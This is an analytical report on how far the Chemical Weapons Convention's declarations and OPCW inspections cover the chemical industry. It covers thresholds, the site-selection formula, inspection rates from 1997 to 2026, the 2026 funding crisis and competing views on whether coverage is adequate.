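# How much of the chemical industry the Chemical Weapons Convention's declarations and inspections cover

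## What plants must declare and when inspectors may visit

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its member countries from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they own. It came into force on 29 April 1997 and binds 193 countries, known as States Parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the treaty through its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, which includes the inspectors. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in July 2023, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Most inspections now take place at civilian chemical plants,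 which accounted for 200 of 229 in 2024, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025).

Under Article II, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. The same rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, applies to precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic chemicals. The ban therefore covers a newly invented poison as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon, even if it is on none of the treaty's three lists of chemicals, the Schedules. The Schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures", meaning declaration and inspection, according to the treaty text that India's National Authority CWC reprints.

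Phosgene shows why inspectors check civilian plants. It caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and manufacturers now use it in bulk to make polyurethane foam and polycarbonate plastic. Phosgene made for foam is chemically the same as phosgene made for shells, so inspectors can't determine its intended use by testing it. They can check whether a plant does what its declaration describes and whether anyone there is also making a warfare agent. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms expecting a visit, gives the purpose as building confidence that countries are keeping their word and deterring those tempted to break it.

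### The four types of facility

The treaty's Verification Annex divides civilian facilities into four types, each with its own rules.

Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and sulfur mustard, and some of their immediate precursors. These chemicals have little or no peaceful use. According to the *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes (testing gas masks, for example). It must do most of its production at a "single small-scale facility", where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective work, and additional facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for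 research or medicine do not have to declare anything.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could go into weapons but also have some legitimate uses, though not large-scale commercial ones. For example, thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, but it can be converted into mustard gas in one step. Part A of the schedule lists toxic chemicals, with an asterisk next to the incapacitating agent BZ, and Part B lists precursors. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene.

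The last type, the "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), is a site that makes unlisted "discrete organic chemicals", roughly any definable carbon compound apart from carbon's oxides and sulfides and the metal carbonates. The equipment matters because a site that can make pesticides or drug ingredients may also be able to make chemical weapons. According to the *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. The threshold is lower for "PSF plants", which make compounds with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements that occur in nerve agents and mustard gas.

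The table gives the annual quantities above which each duty begins.

| Facility type | Declare above | Inspectable above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount at the small-scale or protective facility; 100 g elsewhere | Every declared facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2, part A with asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
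| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| OCPF, all unlisted organics at the site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| OCPF, one PSF chemical at one plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The notice period ends when the team arrives at the plant, except for Schedule 1 facilities, where it ends when the team arrives in the country. Inspectors and their hosts can agree to extend a visit.

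The activities that trigger a declaration also differ. The *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a plant site to declare if it produced, processed or consumed enough of a Schedule 2 chemical in any of the past three years, or expects to next year. The *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the same website, covers only production, either last year or expected next year, so a factory that buys a Schedule 3 chemical and uses it up doesn't need to file a plant declaration for it. OCPF declarations depend only on last year's production.

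*Chemical Industry Inspections*, a manual from India's National Authority CWC for officials who escort inspectors, says inspection thresholds are "generally ten times" the declaration thresholds. That is true only for Schedule 2. For Schedule 3 the ratio is under seven, and for most OCPFs the two thresholds are the same, so a site that makes enough to declare also makes enough to be inspected. The exception is a site that makes, say, 100 tonnes of a fluorine compound and no other organic chemicals, which must declare but is not open to routine inspection.

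### How the Secretariat picks sites

The treaty requires "systematic verification" of Schedule 1 facilities through visits and on-site instruments, with the frequency based on risk. An inspectable Schedule 2 site should have its first inspection within a year of first declaring its activity. After that, the Secretariat decides how often to return based on the toxicity of the chemicals, the quantities stored, the plant's capacity and how easily its operators could convert it.

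A computer selects Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs for inspection at random, with weights for geographical spread and for what the Secretariat knows about each site. Each country can receive only a limited number of these inspections a year.

The weighting for OCPFs is public. In *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), the OPCW set out a relevance score, A15:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

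N is the number of plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals. M is 3 for output between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year and 1 otherwise. G is 1, 3 or 7, depending on the product group. P is 7 if the site has a PSF plant and 1 if not. A is 1 unless inspectors visited within the past ten years, in which case it is the number of years since their visit divided by ten.

For example, a pesticide maker with an output of 3,000 tonnes might have two plants, one of them a PSF plant, and have had no visit in the past decade. Its score would be 2^1.5 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1, or about 416. A single plant making 50,000 tonnes of a product in the lowest product group, with no PSF production and no recent visit, would score 1.

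The Secretariat then sorts each country's never-inspected sites into thirds by score. After setting aside a share of the year's inspections for repeat visits, it assigns 85% of the rest to the top third, 10% to the middle and 5% to the bottom. This moderately favors higher-relevance sites. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) found that they made up 22% of inspectable OCPFs and 40% of the OCPF inspections in the 2022 plan. Nearly all of that gap came from the sorting into thirds. Within each third, a higher score made little difference, although the 2011 design gave higher-scoring sites better odds there too.

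### One plant, from declaration to report

Suppose the pesticide maker is in northern England, and 400 of its 3,000 tonnes in 2024 were a weedkiller containing phosphorus. It deals first with its own government, through the national authority that every State Party has for the Convention. The British authority is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. It contacts about 350 organisations a year, and they must by law supply the information it requests, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

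Early in 2025 the company declares its name, address, main activities, number of plants and output. It reports output in broad bands, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes for the site and 200 to 1,000 tonnes for the PSF plant. The treaty does not require it to name the weedkiller. A Schedule 2 declaration is far more detailed and includes the name of each chemical, exact amounts, purposes and the kind of customer.

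The authority has 90 days from the end of the year to pass the declarations on to the OPCW. Britain sent its declarations for 2024 on 18 March 2025. Sites with scheduled chemicals must also file forecasts. The deadlines for the 2026 forecasts were 2 October 2025 for Schedule 1 and 1 November 2025 for Schedules 2 and 3, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

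The Secretariat then draws the OCPFs it will inspect. It selected those for 2022 on 5 November 2021. If it keeps to that calendar, our plant will enter the draw in November 2025 for a possible inspection in 2026, based on what it made in 2024.

If a plant is selected for inspection, the company learns by telephone as soon as the OPCW has notified the national authority, at least five days before the team arrives at the plant. According to the UK government guide, two to four inspectors land at a designated airport, where British officials check their passports, their equipment and the mandate that sets out what they may do. The inspectors must be at the plant within 12 hours. Two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down usually escort them.

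The company opens with a briefing of up to three hours, which matters because the team arrives knowing little or nothing about the manufacturing processes. A tour may follow. The team then inspects the plant and checks its records against the declaration. At an OCPF, the inspectors see records only where they and the host government agree that it would help, and they may take samples but don't have to. The Indian escort manual describes an OCPF inspection as "usually in the nature of a site tour".

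The inspectors have 24 hours for all this and up to another 24 to write their preliminary findings. They review these findings with the company and its escorts. Within ten days, a final report goes to the government for comment. If the report leaves questions open, the Secretariat pursues them with the national authority. Otherwise, the Secretariat files the report.

### Coverage, revisit interval and three denominators

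Inspection coverage is the number of inspections in a year divided by the number of inspectable facilities. Its inverse is the revisit interval, the average number of years between inspections of the same facility at that rate. With 100 inspectable facilities and 5 inspections a year, coverage is 5% and the revisit interval is 20 years.

The interval is an average, so any one plant may go longer or shorter between inspections. If inspectors picked five of the hundred plants at random each year, regardless of earlier visits, a given plant would have a 95% chance of not being picked in any one year and about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of not being picked in twenty years. The OPCW's separate pool for repeat visits changes those odds, but plants are still not inspected in a fixed rotation.

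Averages across plant types can also mislead. Suppose 4 of the 100 plants are Schedule 2 sites and 96 are OCPFs, and two of the five visits go to Schedule 2 sites. Inspectors then visit 50% of the Schedule 2 sites each year, returning every two years, and about 3% of the OCPFs, returning every 32 years. The overall figure of 5% describes neither group. The British guide reports a similar split from experience, with visits every two to three years at Schedule 1 sites and every three to four at Schedule 2 sites, and says no estimate is possible for the rest.

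The inspection rate also depends on which plants are counted. If the hundred inspectable plants belonged to a country with 110 declared plants and 1,000 chemical plants in total, the same five visits would come to 5% of inspectable plants, 4.5% of declared plants and 0.5% of all chemical plants.

Two of these denominators are known worldwide. By the OPCW's count, States Parties had declared 5,502 facilities at the end of 2024, of which 5,072 were inspectable. Schedule 2 accounts for more than half of the difference, since only 229 of its 457 declared facilities were inspectable. All 28 Schedule 1 facilities were inspectable, as were 374 of 400 under Schedule 3 and 4,441 of 4,617 OCPFs. OCPFs make up 88% of the inspectable total, so they largely determine any coverage figure for the whole industry.

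Neither count is exact. Both add up the totals for each type, so a site that falls under two types is probably counted twice. Both also depend on what governments report, which can be wrong. In 2024, inspectors arrived at three OCPFs that were not inspectable but had seemed to be because of errors in their declarations.

There is no official count of all chemical plants, but the number is certainly in the tens of thousands. British figures give some idea of what falls below the thresholds. In 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 66 organisations declared production of unlisted organic chemicals, nine declared under Schedule 2, one under Schedule 1 and none under Schedule 3. Another 253 entries came from organisations that handled or traded scheduled chemicals in smaller amounts, which the OPCW receives only as national totals. Those totals do not include makers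 of unlisted chemicals below the thresholds.

Routine inspectors have no right to visit such places, but a challenge inspection could reach them. Any State Party may ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another State Party, declared or not, at 12 hours' notice, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. No State Party has ever requested a challenge inspection.

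## How much of declared industry has been inspected, 1997 to 2026

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so in practice the OPCW checks civilian plants only through routine inspections. It made 200 in 2024, each at a different facility, covering about 4% of the 5,072 facilities open to inspection. At that pace, it would take about 25 years to make as many inspections as there are facilities.

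### Coverage in 2024

The counts in the table come from the OPCW report on 2024, and the revisit intervals follow from them.

| Facility type | Declared | Inspectable | Inspected | Coverage | Revisit interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 years |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 years |
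| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 25 years |

Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 facilities made up 5% of the inspectable total and received 27% of the visits. The other 4,815 facilities received 147 visits a year, an average of one visit per facility every 33 years.

Even at the top of the table, most facilities went the whole year without a visit: 17 of the 28 that handle warfare agents and 187 of the 229 inspectable Schedule 2 sites. The Schedule 2 interval is also longer than the three to four years that firms should expect according to the British government's guide. Inspectors would need to make about 65 visits a year, instead of 42, to reach every Schedule 2 site worldwide once every three and a half years. British sites may be inspected more often than average, since the Secretariat sets the frequency for each site according to its risk.

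Schedule 3 sites had slightly lower coverage than OCPFs, which is odd because Schedule 3 sites make chemicals on the treaty's lists, including phosgene. But the numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion, since two more visits to Schedule 3 sites would have reversed the order.

The 32-year average for OCPFs combines two groups that are inspected at different rates. If visits in 2024 were split between higher-relevance sites and the rest as they were in the 2022 plan, about 980 higher-relevance sites received 55 visits, or one per site every 18 years. The remaining 3,460 or so received 82, or one per site every 42 years. A pesticide plant with flexible equipment would therefore be more than twice as likely to be inspected in a given year as a plant that makes one simple product.

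Errors in the counts do not change these results much. Excluding the three visits to OCPFs that turned out not to be inspectable lengthens the OCPF interval from 32 years to 33. Double counting sites that fall under two types makes coverage look lower than it is, but there must be at least 4,441 separate sites, the number of inspectable OCPFs. Even if every scheduled facility shared a site with one of those, 200 visits a year would cover 4.5% of sites, for a 22-year interval.

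The Secretariat already allows for these mixed sites when it selects Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs for inspection. Under a method dating from 2014, a mixed site inspected under one set of rules counts as previously inspected under the other. This lowers its chance of being selected again and leaves more inspections for sites that have had none.

### From 1997 to 2019

The first inspections went to sites with scheduled chemicals because the treaty gave them priority. Its Verification Annex called for an initial inspection of each Schedule 2 site, preferably within three years of the treaty's entry into force. The annex did not allow routine inspections of OCPFs, the largest group of plants, until the fourth year, which began in the spring of 2000.

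By August 2025 the OPCW had made 4,891 industry inspections. Its annual totals for 2015 to 2024 add up to 1,923, which leaves 2,968 for 1997 to 2014 and the first eight months of 2025. If inspectors made no more than 241 visits in those eight months, they made at least 2,727 before 2015, so the average for 1997 to 2014 was between 155 and 170 a year.

From 2015 to 2019 the OPCW carried out 241 inspections each year, roughly one and a half times the earlier average. OCPFs probably accounted for most of the increase. Their share of inspections rose from zero in the first three years to more than two-thirds in 2024, and Schedules 1 and 2 together have only 257 inspectable facilities.

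The number of inspections was exactly 241 for five years in a row because member countries fix it in the OPCW's budget and the Secretariat plans its year to meet it. The number of inspectable plants changes with the chemical industry and with how well governments report, so the average interval between inspections can change without anyone deciding to change it. If the number of plants grew by a tenth while the budget stayed at 200 inspections a year, the interval would lengthen from 25 years to 28.

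The cumulative total of 4,891 inspections is close to the number of facilities now open to inspection, but many were repeat visits to the same Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 facilities. At the 2024 rate of 53 a year, inspections of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 facilities would account for about 1,500 of the total, leaving about 3,400 for the 4,815 Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. If each of those 3,400 inspections had been at a different plant, and none of those plants had since closed, about 30% of the 4,815 would never have been inspected. The true share is probably higher, because some plants have closed and the Secretariat reserves part of each year's draw for repeat visits.

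### The drop since 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic cut inspections to a third of their earlier level, and the number has not fully recovered. The next table uses the OPCW's annual figures. Its third column compares each year's total with the 5,072 facilities inspectable at the end of 2024, so changes in that column reflect only the number of inspections. "Multi-site trips" are what the OPCW calls sequential inspections, in which a team visits more than one site before going home.

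| Year | Industry inspections | Revisit interval, at the 2024 count | Multi-site trips | Inspections with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 241 | 21 years | 59 | 11 |
| 2016 | 241 | 21 years | 54 | 11 |
| 2017 | 241 | 21 years | 58 | 10 |
| 2018 | 241 | 21 years | 58 | 9 |
| 2019 | 241 | 21 years | 60 | 6 |
| 2020 | 82 | 62 years | 20 | 1 |
| 2021 | 80 | 63 years | 21 | 0 |
| 2022 | 160 | 32 years | 34 | 0 |
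| 2023 | 196 | 26 years | 48 | 1 |
| 2024 | 200 | 25 years | 54 | 6 |

Inspectors made 718 visits from 2020 to 2024, compared with the 1,205 they would have made at the old rate of 241 a year. The shortfall of 487 equals about two years of inspections at that rate, and 320 of it arose in 2020 and 2021, when travel was hardest.

The gap in 2024 has a different cause. The budget for that year provided for 200 inspections, and the Secretariat carried out all of them. Member countries approved the budget on 29 November 2023 (OPCW, 2023). By then the United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile, which ended one of the largest demands on inspectors' time. Non-routine missions, which are separate from the regular inspections of plants and old weapons, still took 820 inspector-days in 2024, more than a third as many as industry inspections took.

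Inspectors can make more visits on a limited travel budget by combining several sites in one trip. In 2024 they made 54 of these multi-site trips, 42 within a single country and 12 across a border. Each trip covers at least two sites, so together they must have accounted for more than half of the year's 200 inspections. Multi-site trips have recovered somewhat faster than inspections as a whole, rising from 25 per hundred inspections in 2019 to 27 in 2024.

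An inspection counts towards coverage whether or not inspectors take samples. They took and analysed samples at 11 plants in 2015 and at six in 2019, so sampling was already declining before the pandemic. They did so only twice from 2020 to 2023, and six times in 2024, or in 3% of that year's inspections.

### The budget for 2026 and 2027

On 25 November 2025, the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all member countries, adopted the organisation's two-year budget for 2026 and 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The budget provides for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, as India (2025) noted in a statement to the meeting.

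Raising inspections from 200 to 210 a year would shorten the average interval by about a year, to 24 years. At 241 inspections, it would return to 21. The least-visited plants, Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, could see a larger change. If they received all the extra inspections at 241, and Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 facilities kept their 53, their interval would fall from 33 years to 26.

In its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed the planned return to 241 inspections in 2027. India also supported it, as a restoration of the old level and not an increase, and urged the Secretariat to make sure that all 241 took place. The second year of each two-year budget comes up for review midway, so the number could still be revised before 2027 began. At the Executive Council in October 2025, India had already suggested using money left over from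 2024 as a reserve in case that happened. This money came from late contributions, miscellaneous income and funds set aside but never spent.

The review came a year later. The Council adopted a decision on the draft 2027 budget on 7 October 2026, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of *OPCW institutional documents*. The full Conference met from 23 to 27 November. By then the more pressing problem was that the OPCW had not received much of its 2026 funding.

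### The 2026 funding crisis

Member countries fund the OPCW through yearly contributions, and the United States owes the largest share. In late October, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warned that Washington had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. On 20 November, the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff by email that the largest contributor had not paid its 2026 contribution in full. The Reuters report *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) put the missing sum at a quarter of the €83 million annual budget and attributed it largely to the United States.

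News reports gave two dates for a suspension of work, 1 December and 1 January. Both are correct, because Dallafior announced two separate measures when the Conference opened on 23 November.

She had already ordered all units of the Secretariat to pause operational activity from 1 December while it took stock and revised its plans for 2027, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026). She also warned that unless the overdue contributions arrived very soon, the OPCW would have to suspend its planned operations from 1 January to avoid defaulting on its financial obligations, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

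An order to all units would presumably cover the inspectors, who belong to the Secretariat, and so stop industry inspections in December. But neither RIA Novosti nor Kommersant mentioned industry inspections, and such a general order could allow exceptions. Deutsch named the destruction of banned munitions in Syria as the work at risk.

The December pause by itself would make little difference to coverage. If the 210 inspections planned for 2026 were spread evenly over the year, inspectors would have carried out about 192 by the end of November. That is 3.8% of inspectable facilities, compared with 3.9% in 2024.

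A suspension that continued into 2027 would matter more. With 241 inspections planned, each month without any would mean about 20 fewer. A three-month halt would leave about 180 for the year, fewer than in 2023, unless the Secretariat could make up the lost visits later. Cutting inspections in proportion to the missing quarter of the budget would also leave about 180. The actual cut could be deeper, because the OPCW must keep paying its permanent staff during a pause, and most of the savings it can make quickly are in their travel.

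## Four views on whether the coverage is adequate

How much the funding shortfall matters depends on what the inspections are for. Carrying out 180 a year may do nearly as well as 241 at showing that governments are complying with the convention, but even 241 may be far too few to catch a plant making nerve agent, or may go to the wrong plants. There are four broad positions on this, and a government can hold several at once. India, for example, wants more inspections, a flat budget and inspections that do not hinder industry.

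### A modest sample is enough

The treaty is the best evidence for this view, because it caps the Schedule 3 and OCPF visits each country can receive at a level too low for frequent visits to most plants, however much money the OPCW has. The cap is three visits a year plus 5% of the country's declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, up to a maximum of 20, according to the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011). A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight visits a year, an average of one per site every 12.5 years, and a country with 1,000 can receive 20, or one per site every 50 years.

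Such rare visits can still build confidence. A government that enters all its inspectable plants in a random draw shows it is willing to open any of them, so other governments learn something even about the plants that inspectors never reach. Switzerland's *Risk Assessment of the Different Types of Plant Sites/Facilities Under Article VI* (2008), a paper for the treaty's second Review Conference, describes routine inspections as "confidence-building/transparent measures", but adds that how much confidence they create depends strongly on how often inspectors come and how good their work is. India also called routine inspections a confidence-building measure in March 2025.

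Rare visits may also deter violations. The Secretariat designed the draw for OCPFs with this in mind, reserving 15% of first-time visits for the two-thirds of sites with lower scores. The OPCW described the split as "a balance between targeting and the deterrence factor of inspections". If every visit went to the top third, inspectors would see more of the worrying plants, but the owner of a low-scoring plant would know it would not be inspected. A fixed rota has a similar flaw, since a plant that had just been inspected could count on decades without another visit.

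Cost is another constraint. The budget for 2026 and 2027 keeps to "zero nominal growth", so the total does not rise in cash terms and inflation reduces what it can buy. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* commends the Secretariat for this. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, Dallafior's predecessor as Director-General, said that travel and missions were getting more expensive, security was worsening, and inspectors faced restrictions in several countries. He warned that if this continued, the Secretariat might not manage all 210 industry inspections planned for 2026. Multi-site trips already account for more than half of the visits, so the Secretariat has made much of the easiest saving.

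Inspections also take up companies' time. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Kumar Tuhin*, India's address to the Conference of the States Parties, Tuhin (2025) asked that inspections not impede "the economic and technological advancement of States Parties". The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, uses similar language about the treaty as a whole. In *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, also delivered on behalf of China, Blaak Sow (2026) called for the treaty's article on peaceful cooperation in chemistry to be carried out without hampering development.

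The burden on firms is the weakest part of the case, at least for OCPFs. An OCPF inspection takes a day or two and happens on average once in 32 years. Doubling the number of inspections would still leave an average of 16 years between them. The annual declaration, which a firm must file whether or not it is inspected, is probably a greater burden. Firms with Schedule 2 sites have a stronger complaint, since their inspections are longer and happen every few years.

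The budget argument is stronger, but it concerns how many inspections the OPCW can afford, not how many would be enough. Arias never called 200 or 210 inspections sufficient, and he told the OPCW Council that the Secretariat still gave industry inspections the highest priority. A government can also want a flat budget without accepting a small sample. India's *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement of October 2025, argued that zero nominal growth left room for 241 inspections in 2026, since the draft budget already included that number for 2027.

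### There are too few visits

Britain and India have both pressed for a return to 241 inspections a year. India bases its case partly on the Conference's 2023 decision to restore that number in 2026 and 2027, which Tuhin (2025) recalled in *National Statement of India at the 110th Session*. By October 2025 the draft budget had cut the figure for 2026 to 210, and Tuhin objected to putting off such decisions "year after year". In its statement on the final budget, India urged the Secretariat to pay for the inspections by spending less on administration.

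Britain argues from trust between governments. At the Conference in November 2025, the UK government called industry verification "a cornerstone of the Convention" and asked for adequate resources for it "on an ongoing basis". Four months later, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the British ambassador, Chris Rampling, again backed 241 inspections. In the same sentence he asked for more money from the regular budget for the missions in Syria, so Britain did not intend the extra industry visits to take resources from those missions.

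That March, Tuhin (2026) told the Council in *National Statement of India at the 111th Session* that the year's inspections were on track, while Arias warned that the plan might fail. The figures up to then supported India's view. Arias reported 91 industry inspections since the previous October, 46 of them before the end of 2025, which leaves 45 for the first ten weeks of 2026. An even pace towards the year's 210 would have produced about 40. But Arias's warning was about the rest of the year, and the funding crisis has since made it more credible.

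The one solid argument for 241 inspections a year is that the number is feasible, since inspectors managed it five years in a row. But neither government has explained why the old number is the right one. Tuhin also acknowledged that the chemical industry is growing. If the number of inspectable plants rose by a tenth, inspectors would need to make 265 visits a year to inspect plants as often as 241 visits allow today.

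A target based on results, such as inspecting every Schedule 3 site and OCPF once in ten years, would require about 480 visits a year to those two types alone. The treaty would not allow this, because its national ceiling on inspections is too low for a ten-year cycle in any country with more than 60 such sites. That level of coverage would require a change to the treaty as well as more money.

### The visits go to the wrong plants

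Suppose one factory mixes a Schedule 2 flame retardant into foam, and another makes pesticide ingredients from unlisted chemicals in reactors that its staff can switch between products. Inspectors will probably return to the foam factory sooner, because at the 2024 rate they visit each inspectable Schedule 2 site every 5.5 years on average and each higher-relevance OCPF about every 18 years. People who rank sites by the hazard of the chemical think this order is right, but those who rank them by what the plant could make would reverse it, because the pesticide plant could make many other things and the foam factory has only mixing vessels.

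The treaty ranks sites mostly by the chemicals they handle. UK government guidance for companies (2016) describes the Schedules as "roughly based on the degree of commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare". The reasoning is that a site holding sarin, or an ingredient one step away from mustard gas, has already done much of the work of making a weapon. Inspectors can also learn more at Schedule 2 sites, which declare exact quantities, because they can compare what came in with what went out and notice if some is missing. OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites report only broad ranges, so a large amount could go missing without showing up in their declarations.

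Switzerland accepted that last point but still argued for ranking by plant. Its paper defined risk as the probability of illicit weapons production multiplied by the damage, and judged each site on its chemicals, equipment and what its staff do. The table shows how inspectors had spread their visits by the end of 2007, and which sites Switzerland considered most relevant within each type.

| Facility type | Inspectable sites | Inspections, 1997–2007 | Inspections per site | Most relevant sites, according to Switzerland |
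|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 27 | 182 | 6.7 | Four facilities able to make agents by the tonne |
| Schedule 2 | 141 | 405 | 2.9 | Any site working with part A chemicals, and large producers of part B |
| Schedule 3 | 430 | 218 | 0.5 | Smaller, multipurpose plants |
| OCPF | About 5,000 | 521 | 0.1 | Multipurpose plants making phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine compounds in batches |

On this reading, most Schedule 1 facilities were getting more attention than they deserved. The other 23 were laboratory-scale operations that inspectors already knew well. Switzerland saw a similar problem in Schedule 2. In 2006, 173 of the 471 declared sites only processed the chemicals, typically by blending them into foams, dyes or inks in vessels unsuited to making new compounds. Sites that consume a Schedule 2 chemical as a starting material usually have reactors built for synthesis, often made of corrosion-resistant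 metal. Yet in 2000 the Secretariat had put processors and consumers of part B chemicals in the same risk group.

The two rankings differ most over Schedule 3. Switzerland placed very large plants below smaller ones because a plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of phosgene a year has fixed pipes and runs continuously, so its operators could not easily make anything else. But phosgene is already a weapon, so the plant would not need to be converted. Switzerland thought it "rather unlikely" that governments would still use Schedule 3 chemicals as weapons, although it also found the brisk trade in them worrying. Surveying equipment cannot test that judgement, because it concerns governments' intentions.

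Switzerland concluded that a proper assessment "does not necessarily reflect the hierarchy of the Schedules". It named no government that defended the hierarchy. The 2008 Review Conference moved partway towards the Swiss position by calling it desirable to direct OCPF inspections at more relevant sites. The Executive Council took up the idea in 2010 and appointed two ambassadors, Fauziah Mohamad Taib and Pieter de Savornin Lohman, to lead consultations. Their June 2011 report led to the scoring formula that the Secretariat still used for its 2022 inspections.

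Supporters of the plant ranking got only part of what they wanted from the formula. Switzerland had asked for fuller declaration forms, because the existing ones don't collect enough information to show how relevant a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF is. The two ambassadors recommended improving the targeting without asking governments for more information. The Secretariat therefore has to infer a plant's flexibility from its product group, its output and the number of plants on the site. The formula has no term for batch production or corrosion-resistant reactors, the features that Switzerland thought most informative.

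Even so, the Secretariat expected 54% of OCPF visits to go to sites scoring 100 or more and only 16% to sites scoring below 10. But the formula ranks OCPFs only against one another, so it cannot move a visit from a foam factory under Schedule 2 to a pesticide plant. It was also meant to be temporary, until governments agreed on a permanent method, but the OPCW (2023) still called it the interim methodology in its eleventh year.

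Governments and the OPCW's Secretariat are now discussing how to divide visits between types. In its *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025), the OPCW promises to help governments with a "comprehensive review" of industry verification. The talks take place in a forum called the Industry Cluster, and Ambassador Mohamed Basri of Morocco reported on them to the Council in March 2026. According to Tuhin, they also cover how to assess the risk of Schedule 2 sites and how often to return to them.

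Inspections shifted slightly towards Schedule 2 sites in 2025. Arias told the OPCW Council that the year's 200 inspections, in 39 countries, had covered 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 OCPFs. That was seven more Schedule 2 inspections and seven fewer OCPF inspections than in 2024. Based on the 2024 counts of inspectable sites, the interval between inspections fell from 5.5 years to 4.7 for Schedule 2 sites and rose from 32 years to 34 for OCPFs. Arias gave no reason for the shift and announced no new formula.

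A likely reason is the backlog of Schedule 2 inspections. India said in March 2025 that the talks aimed to reduce it. The Swiss figures suggest that the backlog arose because the number of inspectable sites grew faster than the number of inspections. Up to the end of 2007, inspectors made about 38 Schedule 2 visits a year, enough to reach each of the 141 inspectable sites every 3.7 years. In 2024 they made 42 visits, but there were 229 inspectable sites.

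The Secretariat can clear a backlog by making more visits or by deciding that fewer are due. India seems alert to the second possibility. Tuhin insisted that any new risk method must have the agreement of all States Parties, in no way dilute the existing regime, and fit Article XI, the treaty's article on economic and technological development. These conditions protect the present arrangement without favouring either chemicals or plants. They also let any single government block a change, and governments have already gone more than a decade without agreeing on a permanent method for OCPFs.

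### The main danger lies outside declared industry

A government that wants to make chemical weapons has good reason to do it at a site it has not declared. Routine inspections do not reach undeclared sites, however many the OPCW makes each year. On this view, extra effort should go into intelligence, investigations and challenge inspections.

The usual example is Syria, which amended its declaration in June 2026 to add sites and munitions missing from the original, as the human rights group SNHR reported. Poisonings also show the limits of inspecting factories. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that epibatidine, a toxin originally found in frogs, had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison. They relied on analysis of samples from his body. Chemists have been able to make epibatidine in the laboratory since the 1990s, and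 making enough to kill one person does not require a declarable factory.

The five governments followed up through Article IX, which lets a State Party ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another. The Council's chairperson forwarded their request to Russia on 5 March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). Russia made a statement at the meeting that followed, and the Council kept the matter on its agenda. Chad, Benin and Mauritania had used the same procedure in 2025 to question Sudan. This procedure is much milder than a challenge inspection because the state being questioned doesn't have to admit inspectors.

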